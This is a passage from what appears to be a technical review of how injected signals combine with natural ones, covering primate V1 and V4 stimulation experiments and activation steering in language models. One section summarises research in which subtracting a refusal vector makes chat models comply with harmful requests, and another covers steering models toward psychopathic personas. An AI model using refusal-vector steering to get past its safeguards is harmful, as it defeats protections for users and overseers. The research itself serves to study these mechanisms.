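| Separate detectors, or a maximum, with independent noise | 87.5% | 95% |
| Signals add, each with its own independent noise | 83% | 92% |
| Maximum with fully shared noise | 75% | 90% |
| Attention to the better site only | 75% | 90% |
| Normalization weights each signal by its share of the total | 75% | 86% |

Testing sites of unequal strength distinguishes normalization from the maximum rule, because under normalization the weaker signal weakens the stronger one. It also rules out saturation at a later stage, because if that stage were already saturated at 75% correct, a stronger current couldn't bring one site to 90%.

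To test for limited attention, the experimenter can mix single and paired trials unpredictably. A monkey that attends to one of two equal sites at random will miss a single current whenever it attends to the wrong site, so its single-site score will fall from 75% to 62.5%. Its paired score will stay at 75% because a pair always includes the attended site. If the two scores remain equal, the experimenter still has to record at both sites on each trial to find out whether they share noise.

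The normalization row applies only to strong signals, because normalization approaches addition when signals are weak. *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* reproduces a related change in MT, where neurons combine two moving stimuli differently at contrasts below 30% than at contrasts above 40%.

### Why a small benefit is easy to miss

If two sites give 80% and 60% alone, separate detectors predict 84% for the pair and the maximum rule predicts 80%. With 200 trials in each condition, the standard error of the measured difference between the pair and the stronger site is nearly 4 percentage points.

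Running more trials creates another problem, because stimulation changes the detection threshold. Cone and colleagues measured thresholds twice at each V1 site, with 100 trials per measurement, and the second threshold was about 7% higher on average. At sites that they stimulated heavily over several days, thresholds rose by 3.8% per 1,000 trials. These monkeys became worse at detecting the current, so the result doesn't show that stimulation interferes with vision. But if an experimenter tests two sites together after testing each alone, the rise could cancel a real benefit of stimulating both. Kim and colleagues avoided this by interleaving single and multiple stimulation.

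Training can change thresholds much more, and in the other direction. According to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, Ni and Maunsell found that a few thousand practice trials reduced the current monkeys needed to detect stimulation from about 50 microamperes to 5. Monkeys evidently learn to use an injected signal. A monkey that practises with one site at a time may learn to look for activity at any site without learning to combine signals across sites, so a maximum-like result might reflect its training.

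Comparing a group of electrodes with the best single one also favours the maximum rule. If four electrodes all have a true threshold of 30 microamperes, and each is measured with a standard error of 3, the lowest of the four measurements will average about 27 by chance. The four electrodes together would need to lower the threshold by 10% just to match it. This kind of selection might have hidden some of the true benefit of combining electrodes in Kim and colleagues' comparison with the best electrode.

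### Light that helps only when the tuning matches

In *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*, Andrei, Pojoga and colleagues (2019) used light to activate a small group of V1 neurons while two monkeys looked for a faint grating. The grating appeared on half of the trials, and the light came on during a random half, whether or not there was a grating. The monkeys only had to report whether the grating was present, so its orientation was irrelevant.

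The light mainly activated neurons in a region about 190 micrometres across. In "near" sessions, the grating's orientation was within 45° of the one these neurons preferred, with an average difference of 27°. In "far" sessions, the average difference was 66°. The light raised firing rates by similar amounts in both, but it improved detection only in the near condition, by 9.9% and 7.6% at the two lowest contrasts. In 12 sessions, the researchers randomly mixed near and far gratings and found the same difference in detection, so the result doesn't depend on comparing separate days.

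The near result is good evidence that the two signals combined. When there was no grating, the light didn't make the monkeys more likely to report one, so it was apparently undetectable by itself. An undetectable signal doesn't improve detection under either the maximum rule or independent detection, but the light helped the monkeys detect the grating.

The light may have helped by reducing noise as well as by adding signal. In the near condition with faint gratings, it reduced noise correlations, the tendency of neurons' firing to vary together from trial to trial, by 28%. Andrei and colleagues estimated that the population's signal-to-noise ratio rose by 20.1%, but would have risen by only 10.6% from the higher firing rates alone. By this estimate, about half of the improvement came from less shared noise.

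The far result is much harder to interpret. Andrei and colleagues suggest that the brain first pools neurons with similar preferences and then bases detection on the most active pool, which would be a maximum over pools instead of single neurons. They argue that if every neuron were a separate detector, the light should have increased reports in all conditions. That argument counts against single-neuron detectors, but not against two separate pools. If the monkey detects the grating with probability $p$ and never detects the light alone, the maximum rule and independent detection both predict $p$.

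A brighter light would separate these two explanations. If the monkey detected the light alone on 30% of trials and a far grating alone on 50%, independent detection would predict 65% for both together, and the maximum rule would predict 50%. The experimenter would have to reward the monkey for reporting either one, because the original task counted a response to the light alone as an error.

The 45° limit also needs caution because the researchers chose it to divide the two conditions. In their model, the weight on the light's signal declines gradually, with no sharp boundary, as $e^{-0.06\Delta\theta}$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the difference in orientation in degrees. The weight is about 0.20 at the average near difference and 0.02 at the average far one. The researchers fitted the rate of decline to the monkeys' performance, so the model's match to that performance is weak evidence for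 this particular curve.

This result doesn't straightforwardly explain the 1-millimetre limit for electrodes either. Andrei and colleagues estimate that their pools span a few hundred micrometres of cortex. Electrodes almost a millimetre apart may lie among neurons with very different preferred orientations, yet Ghose and Maunsell's monkeys seemed to sum signals from such electrodes. Those monkeys had learned to detect electrical stimulation, which generally drives cortex more strongly than light does, so the two experiments may have tested different readouts.

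### Light that masks the target

Injecting a signal into V1 can also make a visual target harder to detect. *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation in primate V1* (Chen, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which two monkeys were trained to look at a small white spot whenever it appeared. In some blocks, optogenetic light stimulated V1 on every trial, so the monkeys had to distinguish the light plus the spot from the light alone. They were rewarded only for correct answers about the spot, so they would have done best to ignore the light.

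In two sessions with one monkey, the light made the spot harder to detect, raising the contrast needed by 35% and 64%. The effect was much smaller when the spot appeared 0.6° to 0.7° away, which suggests that the light wasn't just a general distraction. Kienitz, Kouroupaki and Schmid (2022), in *Microstimulation of visual area V4 improves visual stimulus detection*, cite similar interference from electrical stimulation of V1, which delayed eye movements and impaired the detection of visual targets.

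Chen and colleagues also imaged V1 activity during the task, and the two sessions show how a maximum-like response can arise. The figures here are relative to the response to a spot at 50% contrast, which is set to 1. In the earlier session, the light alone produced 0.95 and, on average, halved the response that the spot added. The two together therefore gave roughly 1.45, between the maximum of 1 and the sum of 1.95. Six weeks later, light of the same power produced 3.11 by itself and the spot added almost nothing, so the joint response was close to 3.11, as the maximum rule predicts.

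V1 is unlikely to have acquired a new computation in those six weeks. The neurons had probably produced more of the light-sensitive protein, which made the injected signal stronger. Normalization would reduce the spot's contribution in this way, and Chen and colleagues favour it as at least part of the explanation, but they can't rule out that the light drove some neurons to their limit.

Their measurements at different light levels give a little evidence about whether the neurons were saturated. In the monkey from these two sessions, doubling the power roughly doubled the average response to the light alone, from 17.4 to 37.4 in units of the background variability, so the population as a whole was not at its maximum at the lower power. In the other monkey, doubling the power raised the response only from 9.9 to 12.3, so saturation is more plausible there. The first monkey's data don't rule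 out saturation in individual neurons, because a brighter light may activate new neurons while those already active stay at their maximum rate. Recordings from single neurons could show whether a cell that no longer responds to the spot still fires faster under brighter light.

The behaviour doesn't fit a strict maximum in V1 either. Under that rule, the monkeys should have missed the spot until V1's response to it exceeded the response to the light. But both monkeys could still detect the spot at higher contrasts, even when the light had almost erased the response to it from the images. Chen and colleagues suggest that useful activity survived in deeper layers or in surrounding cortex, where their imaging missed it.

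Andrei and colleagues did not find the loss of sensitivity that Chen and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because Andrei and colleagues used a display more than a hundred times darker and very dim gratings. Whether an injected signal helps or masks a natural one may depend on how active V1 already is.

### A benefit that depends on timing

Kienitz and colleagues stimulated V4, a later visual area whose activity changes with attention, in two monkeys trying to detect a small spot of varying brightness. The 10-microampere current began 0, 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds before the spot appeared. Averaged over these delays, the current lowered the contrast needed to detect the spot by 34% in one monkey and 29% in the other.

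Two details suggest that this effect is not summation, although it resembles it. When the current and the spot began together, the current had no significant effect in either monkey, but when the current began 600 milliseconds earlier, thresholds fell by 50% in one monkey and 32% in the other. The benefit was also as large when the spot appeared on the opposite side of the visual field, where the stimulated neurons would not normally respond to it. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that the current improved attention, which takes a few hundred milliseconds to build up when an animal directs it voluntarily.

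An experimenter who tested only simultaneous onset might have concluded that the signals follow a maximum rule, with the spot determining the outcome and the current contributing nothing, while one who tested only the longest lead might have concluded that the two signals add.

The current might also have signaled that the spot was about to appear, which would improve detection on both sides. Kienitz and colleagues consider this unlikely because the delays varied and many trials had no spot. Playing a sound with the same timing as the current would test this more directly. If the sound lowered thresholds as much as the current did, the current's benefit would be weak evidence about how V4 combines signals.

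## Adding steering vectors against the evidence in a prompt

An experimenter can vary both conflicting signals in small steps. Adding examples to the prompt strengthens the natural signal, and scaling the steering vector strengthens or reverses the injected one. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* with five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. Each question gave the model a statement and asked whether it would say such a thing. The persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the rest.

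The prompt contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by the final question. Llama 3.1 8B was unlikely to answer like these personas by default, but it did so more often as the number of examples grew. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from its prompt without retraining. Bigelow and colleagues also added a difference-of-means vector for the persona at one layer. The signals conflict when positive steering opposes the model's default answers, or when negative steering opposes a long list of examples.

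### Steering and examples as a sum

Bigelow and colleagues propose that the two influences add up in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b + a m + \gamma N^{r}$$

Here $b$ is the model's default leaning, $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. The exponent $r$ is below 1, so each additional example adds less than the one before.

The term $am$ follows from assuming that the model represents a persona as a direction $d$, and that later layers convert the dot product of $d$ with the activation $h$ linearly into log-odds. Adding $md$ to $h$ raises this dot product by $m\lVert d\rVert^2$ for any $h$, so the same edit should shift the log-odds equally for every prompt.

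In the paper's Bayesian interpretation, steering changes the model's prior belief in the persona, and the examples supply evidence. The sum alone doesn't support this interpretation, because anything that shifts the log-odds by an amount independent of $N$ would fit equally well.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one:

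$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + am}{\gamma}\right)^{1/r}$$

Suppose $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $r = 0.5$. Without steering, the crossover is at 36 examples. A steering strength of 1 lowers it to 16, and a strength of −1 raises it to 64. This expresses the effect of steering as an equivalent number of examples, much as physiologists express the effect of a current as an equivalent change in coherence. The conversion isn't constant, since one unit of strength is equivalent to 20 examples in the positive direction and 28 in the negative.

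For each combination of steering strength and prompt length, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the answers over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted the formula's four parameters to 725 such averages per persona. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated strongly with the model's behaviour (0.98), as did its predicted crossover points with the observed ones (0.97). Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, though the predicted crossover points were less accurate for Qwen (a correlation of 0.91). The formula also worked for a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama, and for a task with three answers in which the examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

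These correlations are a weaker test of the formula than they seem. Each left-out group contained two or three neighbouring strengths, so most predictions were interpolations. Many of the averages also level off near 100%, so any formula that puts the boundary in about the right place will correlate highly with them. A stricter test of additivity would add a term proportional to $mN^{r}$ and check whether it improves the predictions. If it doesn't, a unit of steering produces the same shift after 64 examples as after 4.

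### Why the answers can switch abruptly

Bigelow and colleagues describe the results as two phases with a boundary between them, where a slight change in strength or prompt length can change the behaviour dramatically. But the probabilities in their formula change smoothly. With the illustrative numbers and 36 examples, the log-odds are $2m$, so moving the strength from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the persona's answer from 12% to 88%. If we recorded only the top answer, this smooth change would look like a jump, as in the earlier log-odds example.

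Longer answers can exaggerate the effect, because the opening words a model samples become part of its input and count as evidence for what comes next. If the log-odds are zero at the first word, half of the answers will begin in the persona's voice and half in the ordinary one, and most will probably continue as they began. The answers will then form two very different clusters, even though the model was in the same intermediate state before each one.

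However, the model must do more than add the two signals. A vector that added a fixed amount to the log-odds of "yes" would raise the persona's score on half of the statements and lower it on the other half. For steering to work here, later layers have to combine the persona signal with the content of the statement in a way that isn't additive. The two signals can therefore add in determining the persona, while the model's words depend on them in a more complicated way.

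Steering followed the formula's predicted curve only up to a strength of about 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and about 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. At larger strengths, the share of persona answers fell towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on phi-4-mini.

### How normalization shrinks the natural signal

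Some of this behaviour may come from parts that every transformer has. A layer doesn't read the residual stream as it is, but first rescales it to a standard size. In a common version, RMSNorm, the layer reads

$$\hat{h} = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates and $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length, or norm, of the activation. (Fixed gains for each coordinate follow, which don't affect the argument.)

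Suppose the natural activation has norm 10, and the experimenter adds a vector of norm 10 at right angles to it. The sum has norm $\sqrt{100 + 100} \approx 14.1$. After rescaling, the natural component is $10/14.1 \approx 0.71$ of its former size. If the added vector has norm 30, the natural component falls to 0.32. In general, if the edit is $\rho$ times as long as the natural activation, the natural component shrinks by a factor of

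$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

Any vector of the same length as the injected one and at right angles to the natural signal, even a random one, would shrink the natural signal equally in this step. A weaker natural signal afterwards is therefore not enough to conclude that the network suppressed it in favour of the injected one.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests edits from 0 to 1 times the activation's own norm, so its largest edits are as long as the activation itself. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports the size of each edit relative to the typical norm at its layer, so strengths can be compared across layers and models.

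Rescaling alone doesn't pick a winner. Suppose the edit comes just before the final rescaling, and the prompt gives answer A log-odds of $L$ over answer B. If an edit as long as the natural activation would contribute $K$ in favour of B without rescaling, the result is

$$L' = \frac{L - K\rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

The denominator is always positive, so rescaling changes the model's confidence but not the point where the two answers tie, $\rho = L/K$. With $L = K = 4$ and $\rho = 3$, the log-odds are about −2.5 with rescaling and −8 without it. However strong the edit becomes, the rescaled log-odds never go below −4, so the probability of answer A stays above about 2%.

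At an earlier layer, the same shrinkage can result in selection. Suppose a unit responds only when the natural component is at least half its usual size. The unit would still respond when the edit has norm 10, but at norm 30 it would not, and the natural signal would disappear from its output. The threshold that causes this may have nothing to do with conflict.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as steering strength grows without limit, the model's scores for the next word depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt. This happens because each later layer reads a rescaled input, which limits the size of its update, while the added vector keeps growing. So the model hasn't compared the injected signal with the evidence in the prompt, even though the injected signal seems to win completely.

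This could explain why Bigelow and colleagues' results fell to 50%. If the probability of "yes" is some fixed $q$ whatever the question, the average share of persona answers is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A model that always answered yes would also score 50%. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the breakdown to activations leaving the range in which their linear assumption holds, and that explanation is compatible with a model that always answers yes. Splitting the results by whether the persona's answer was yes or no would show whether the model had become undecided or was giving the same answer regardless of the question.

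### Direction and size

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the direction or the size (norm) of an activation carries the information targeted by steering. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. The classifiers did almost as well when all activations had the same norm as they did with the original activations. Classifiers given only the norm performed near chance.

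If direction carries the concept, an edit should be measured by how far it turns the activation. An edit of norm 10 at right angles turns an activation of norm 10 by 45°, but turns one of norm 30 by only 18°. The starting angle also matters, because the same edit turns an activation of norm 10 that starts 120° from the steering direction by 60°, but leaves it 60° from that direction, compared with 45° for one that started at 90°. A fixed coefficient therefore doesn't inject an equally strong signal into every prompt. The problem is probably worse in Gemma, where Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms vary much more than in Llama or Qwen.

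The size of the activations still affected how well the models worked. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept, then made them 20% longer without changing their direction. This changed scores for the targeted behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points, but it reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8.

They suggest that the extra length leaves more room for other information, which fits the arithmetic. At the angle they used, keeping the original norm shrinks the part of the activation at right angles to the concept to about 0.71 of its full length, and making the activation 20% longer brings that part back up to 0.86. Later layers add updates to the residual stream without rescaling it, so the absolute size of what remains could matter. In a conflict experiment, two edits can therefore look equally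 successful on the injected concept while preserving different amounts of the natural signal.

### Averaging and selecting in attention

Attention can also average or select without any special mechanism for conflict. An attention head computes a score $z_j$ for each earlier token and copies a weighted mixture of their value vectors $v_j$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

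An attention head computes its weights by applying the softmax function to the tokens' scores. Suppose one token carries the prompt's evidence and another carries the injected signal. If their scores are equal, the head averages the two, giving each a weight of 50%. A score difference of 1 gives weights of 73% and 27%, and a difference of 4 gives 98% and 2%, which is close to winner-take-all. The same head can therefore average signals or select one, and heads routinely select sharply among tokens in ordinary text.

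Often, though, the experimenter adds the same vector $s$ at every token. Ignoring normalization, each value vector then gains the same extra piece, $\Delta v$. Because the weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_j w_j (v_j + \Delta v) = \sum_j w_j v_j + \Delta v$$

The head passes on the injected signal in full, wherever it attends. Each attention score is a product of a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one, and $s$ changes both. The change in the keys alters every score by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax, so only the change in the query can redirect attention. (This is approximate, since models also encode each token's position in the keys and queries.) Steering every token should therefore have a more reliable effect on what heads copy than on where they attend.

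In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found this pattern in a case study of refusal. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. Subtracting a refusal vector makes them comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones, so in both cases the steering opposes the prompt. Cheng and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then blocked parts of the vector's influence.

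To freeze the attention weights, they ran the model without steering at every word, stored the weights, and used them in the steered run. They froze or removed other effects in a similar way:

| What they blocked | Average loss of steering success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All changes in where heads attend | 8.8 |
| All changes in the values that heads copy | 64 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on those values | 47 |
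| The vector's direct effect on the feed-forward networks | 45 |

The losses overlap, so they don't add up to 100. With the attention weights frozen, the heads kept attending to the same tokens as in the unsteered run, but the model still mostly behaved as the vector steered it to. This counts against the idea that steering overrides the prompt by diverting attention from the harmful part of a request. The loss from freezing attention varied around the average, with Llama losing 11 and 15 points on the two kinds of request and Gemma only 3 and 6.

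Cheng and colleagues' study is weaker evidence about how models combine two separate signals. If a harmful request produces activity along the refusal direction, subtracting the vector may cancel that activity where the vector is applied. The study also covered only one behaviour and steered at one layer of each model. If a vector is added at a single token, attention heads can reduce or increase its influence by attending to that token less or more, so attention weights might matter much more in such experiments.

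### Intermediate answers

Refusal and yes-or-no questions don't allow intermediate answers. An ordered scale does, but an intermediate answer doesn't identify the rule by which the injected and natural signals combine.

Before the softmax turns them into probabilities, the model's scores for possible next words are called logits. Suppose each unit of strength $\alpha$ adds a fixed amount $g_k$ to the logit of word $k$. The word's probability $p_k$ then changes according to

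$$\frac{d \log p_k}{d\alpha} = g_k - \sum_j p_j g_j$$

A word becomes more likely as long as its gain exceeds the probability-weighted average gain. As steering strength grows, that average rises towards the largest gain, so every word with a smaller gain eventually becomes less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this rise and fall in a simplified model and observe it in real models. They also show that the peak comes at different strengths for different prompts. The probability of the whole target concept follows a smoother S-shaped curve, except in some cases where punctuation dominated the output.

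Suppose a model must rate a film as "bad", "fair" or "good". The prompt supports "bad", which has a logit of 4. The logit of "good" starts at 0 and rises by 2 per unit of steering strength, while that of "fair" rises by 1. The table shows the probability of each rating for two starting logits of "fair".

| Strength | "Fair" starts at 3 | "Fair" starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72%, 27%, 1% | 96%, 2%, 2% |
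| 1 | 47%, 47%, 6% | 84%, 4%, 11% |
| 2 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 47%, 6%, 47% |
| 3 | 6%, 47%, 47% | 11%, 4%, 84% |
| 4 | 1%, 27%, 72% | 2%, 2%, 96% |

At a strength of 2, the model that initially gave "fair" a higher probability mostly answers "fair", as if it averaged the signals. The other model almost always answers "bad" or "good", as if it followed only one of them. Both models add the same amounts to the same logits and differ only in how likely "fair" was to begin with. If "bad" counts as 1, "fair" as 2 and "good" as 3, the mean rating is 2 for both models, so the difference is visible only in the full distribution.

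Very few experiments seem to vary steering strength against graded evidence in the prompt, use an ordered scale and report whole distributions. The closest ones, from 2025 and 2026, each lack something important. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. Switching from negative to positive steering changed the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average. But Martorell and Bianchi define a rating as the expected digit, which hides the shape of the distribution. They also used only three steering settings (negative, none and positive) and didn't vary the evidence in the conversation against them.

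*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) edits how strongly each verb favours one sentence structure over another. Reversing this preference in the steering vector reversed its relation to the model's later choice of structure, and setting it to an extreme value for every verb removed the differences between verbs. These are good demonstrations of graded control, but the results are means and slopes. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) steers the interpretation of words like "some", which can imply "not all", at five strengths, but reports only the proportion of answers with that implication.

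### Prompts that flip and prompts that don't move

Averaging over prompts creates a similar problem, and it affects the main result of Bigelow and colleagues, who note that their formula fits averages better than individual outputs. Suppose each prompt keeps its original answer with certainty until the steering strength passes a threshold, and then switches completely. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution across prompts, the share that has switched at strength $m$ is

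$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(am + b)}}$$

Addition predicts this same curve when every prompt shifts smoothly. A near-perfect fit to the averages therefore doesn't show whether the signals add smoothly within each prompt or each prompt makes an all-or-none switch.

Averaging probabilities across prompts can also make the shifts look smaller than they are. Suppose half of the prompts start at log-odds of 4 and half at −4, and steering adds 1 to the log-odds of each. The mean probability rises only from 50% to 52%. Converting those averages back into log-odds gives a shift of 0.08 instead of 1.

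The shifts also differ in direction from item to item. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 36 datasets, steering moved between 3% and 50% of test items the wrong way, depending on the dataset. A common measure of success, which *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also uses, is the slope of the average response as steering strength increases. If 60% of items move up by 1 and 40% move down by 1, the average shift is 0.2, the same as if every item had moved up by 0.2.

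A steering vector probably works better on some prompts than others partly because it averages directions that differ between prompts. Suppose two prompts would respond best to an edit at 0° and a third to one at 150°. The average points to about 24°, which gives 91% of the full effect on the first two prompts but −59% on the third. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a concept's direction rotates from question to question. Concepts with more rotation had lower steering scores, even after a search over layers and strengths (correlation −0.46). Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed the same way.

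Robertson and colleagues add that a poor result at one layer and strength doesn't rule out a good vector. If the prompt outweighs the vector at a fixed setting, the experimenter may just have chosen the wrong layer or strength for that concept.

Some of the variation is systematic and can depend on whether the vector conflicts with the answer the model already leans towards. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector from the average difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. Adding the vector pushed the model towards whichever answer it already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

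Yu and colleagues argue that such vectors represent which answer the model assigns more probability to, not which answer is correct. As evidence, they rebuilt the vector from questions on which the model preferred the wrong answer, keeping the same labels, and it pointed in nearly the opposite direction in a two-dimensional projection. If they are right, the edit amplified the model's natural preference instead of injecting a signal for "correct", and a stronger edit would only have made the prompt appear to override the vector more strongly.

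This conflicts with the assumption that steering shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt. Both results could be right, because they concern different vectors and tasks, and Yu and colleagues tested the reversal in only one model. Still, the conflict means that additivity needs checking for each vector.

An experimenter who can read the log-odds directly can check this by plotting, for each prompt, the shift that steering causes against the log-odds $L$ before steering. Equal shifts give a flat line. Amplification, as in Yu and colleagues' results, gives a line that rises through zero. If the edit replaces the prompt's signal completely, every prompt ends at the same value and the slope is −1. Partial shrinkage through rescaling gives a slope between 0 and −1, about −0.68 when the edit is three times as long as the natural activation. If a switch occurs in only some prompts, the prompts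 would separate into two groups.

Estimating $L$ from a few sampled answers would distort the plot. A prompt whose estimated $L$ was too high by chance would seem to shift downwards, and this error alone would produce a negative slope.

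## Patching and editing a state that later steps use

Suppose a model is working through a series of additions and subtractions and has reached a running total of 12. An edit that changes this total to 20 should make the next result 25 if the next step is "add 5", and 17 if it is "subtract 3". An edit that only makes "25" a more likely answer will produce 25 in both cases. Both edits give 25 after "add 5", so an experimenter also has to change the next step to tell them apart. The persona experiments measured how far steering shifted an answer, so they can't distinguish these two kinds of edit.

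### Editing a hidden bit

Shih, Winnicki and Darve ran this kind of test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of up to six moves and write down the state after each one. A state has three bits. Two of them are easy to work out by counting moves, because each move flips one of them. The third, which they call the hidden bit, depends on the order of the moves. Making two different moves in the opposite order can lead to the same first two bits but the opposite hidden bit. (The model writes all three bits in its text, so "hidden" only means that counting moves doesn't reveal it.)

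The moves follow the multiplication rules of one of two mathematical groups with eight elements, the quaternion group and the dihedral group. Under the quaternion rules, repeating a move called T takes the state round a cycle of four. With the hidden bit after the bar, the cycle is

$$00|0 \;\to\; 01|0 \;\to\; 00|1 \;\to\; 01|1 \;\to\; 00|0$$

and another move, Z, goes round it backwards. Suppose the model has written 01|0 and the next move is T, so the next state should be 00|1. The experimenter now edits the activation at the token for the hidden bit, so that it carries 1 instead of 0, and leaves the written text alone. If the model computes from the edited state, 01|1, then T should lead to 00|0 and Z to 00|1. The same edit should therefore produce a hidden bit of 0 after one move and 1 after the other.

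To make the edit, Shih and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 12 for each state. They then added the difference between the averages for the edited state $\tilde{s}$ and the original state $s$:

$$h' = h + \Pi\,\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is a state's average activation, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 chosen directions. The activation has 3,584 dimensions, but one direction was enough for the full effect under the quaternion rules, and two were enough under the dihedral rules.

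The hidden bit that the model wrote next agreed with the edited state on 80% of trials under the quaternion rules and 91% under the dihedral rules. Equally complex edits in random directions, or in directions at right angles to the chosen ones, produced agreement on about 2% of trials, so the model evidently kept computing from the original state. Agreement stayed at chance in a model trained on the same moves and final answers but without the intermediate states. Training the model to write its states therefore seems to have created an editable state. Mistral-7B gave similar results, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

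Two controls test whether the edit supplied a state or an answer. In one, the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model gave the answer that fitted the actual move more often than the one that fitted the alternative move, by 57 percentage points under the quaternion rules and 68 under the dihedral rules. An edit that favoured a fixed answer would have given a difference of zero.

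The conflicting-continuation control used an activation from a real occasion when the model was in the edited state but about to make a different move. The next hidden bit on that occasion was the opposite of the one the current move required. If the activation had simply carried over its old continuation, the model would have reproduced it. Under the quaternion rules, the model followed the current move on 80% of trials and the old continuation on 20%. Under the dihedral rules, the split was 90% to 10%.

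The 20% may be trials on which the edit failed, with no copying involved. In both groups, flipping the hidden bit before any move also flips it afterwards. Since the bit has only two possible values, the old continuation in this control is also the answer that the *original* state would give.

For the same reason, we can't tell from the answers alone whether an edit flips the state before the move or somehow reverses the result after it. The signal's route is better evidence. Under the quaternion rules, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, from the current hidden bit to the place where the model predicts the next one, removed 94% of the edit's effect, while blocking the matching connection from the visible bits removed almost none. Under the dihedral rules, the route was more spread out, and blocking four connections together removed 69%.

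In these tests, the experimenters supplied a correct trace up to the edit. When the model wrote the trace itself, agreement was 66% under the quaternion rules and 90% under the dihedral rules. Under the dihedral rules, the model stayed with the edited branch on about 86% of trials at each of the next three states. This persistence is weaker evidence than the first step, because once the model has written a state that fits the edit, it can continue from that text even if the edit has no further influence.

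Among the primate experiments, Fetsch and colleagues' study comes closest to this test, because the current they applied affected two later computations: the choice of direction and the decision whether to decline.

### Steering far beyond the natural scale

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which are a type of steering vector. The experimenter finds the few attention heads that contribute most to performing a task, averages their outputs over prompts that demonstrate it, and adds the result to the model's activations.

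In the quaternion task, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new trials, not very far below the 80% for the register edit, which changes the hidden bit. But the function vector changed the activation very differently. It was 2.2 times as long as the register edit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the register's 16 directions. Later layers might still convert it into a change of the hidden bit. Applying the move-swap control to the function vector would test this more directly than comparing the two edits' directions.

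Shih and colleagues also asked whether function vectors recreate the activation a model naturally has when it performs a task. Each prompt gave ten examples of the task and then a query. In a shuffled version, the same outputs appeared next to the wrong inputs, so an English-to-Spanish prompt might pair "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". They applied every intervention to the shuffled prompt to try to restore the correct answer. They used Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate, with 64 new prompts for each task.

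The reference intervention replaced the activation at the final token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The model then preferred the correct answer on every prompt. The table shows the effects of several interventions at the chosen layer alone, each as a percentage of the log-odds gain from the reference intervention.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
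|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector reduced to the natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Natural change, lengthened to match the function vector | 61% | −10% |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same length | 18% | −32% |

The effective vectors were enormous. Going from the shuffled prompt to the correct one typically changed Qwen's activation by a length of 2.74, while the function vector had a length of 211, or 77 times as much. In Llama the ratio was 26. Successful steering therefore didn't recreate the model's natural activation at that layer. (Whether any prompt could produce the steered activation is a separate question.)

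However, the weak effect at natural scale isn't by itself evidence of a different mechanism. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, dividing Qwen's vector by 77 would reduce the effect from 54% to 0.7%, which matches the measured result. For Llama, proportionality predicts about 3%, which is within the margin of error of the measured 1.7%.

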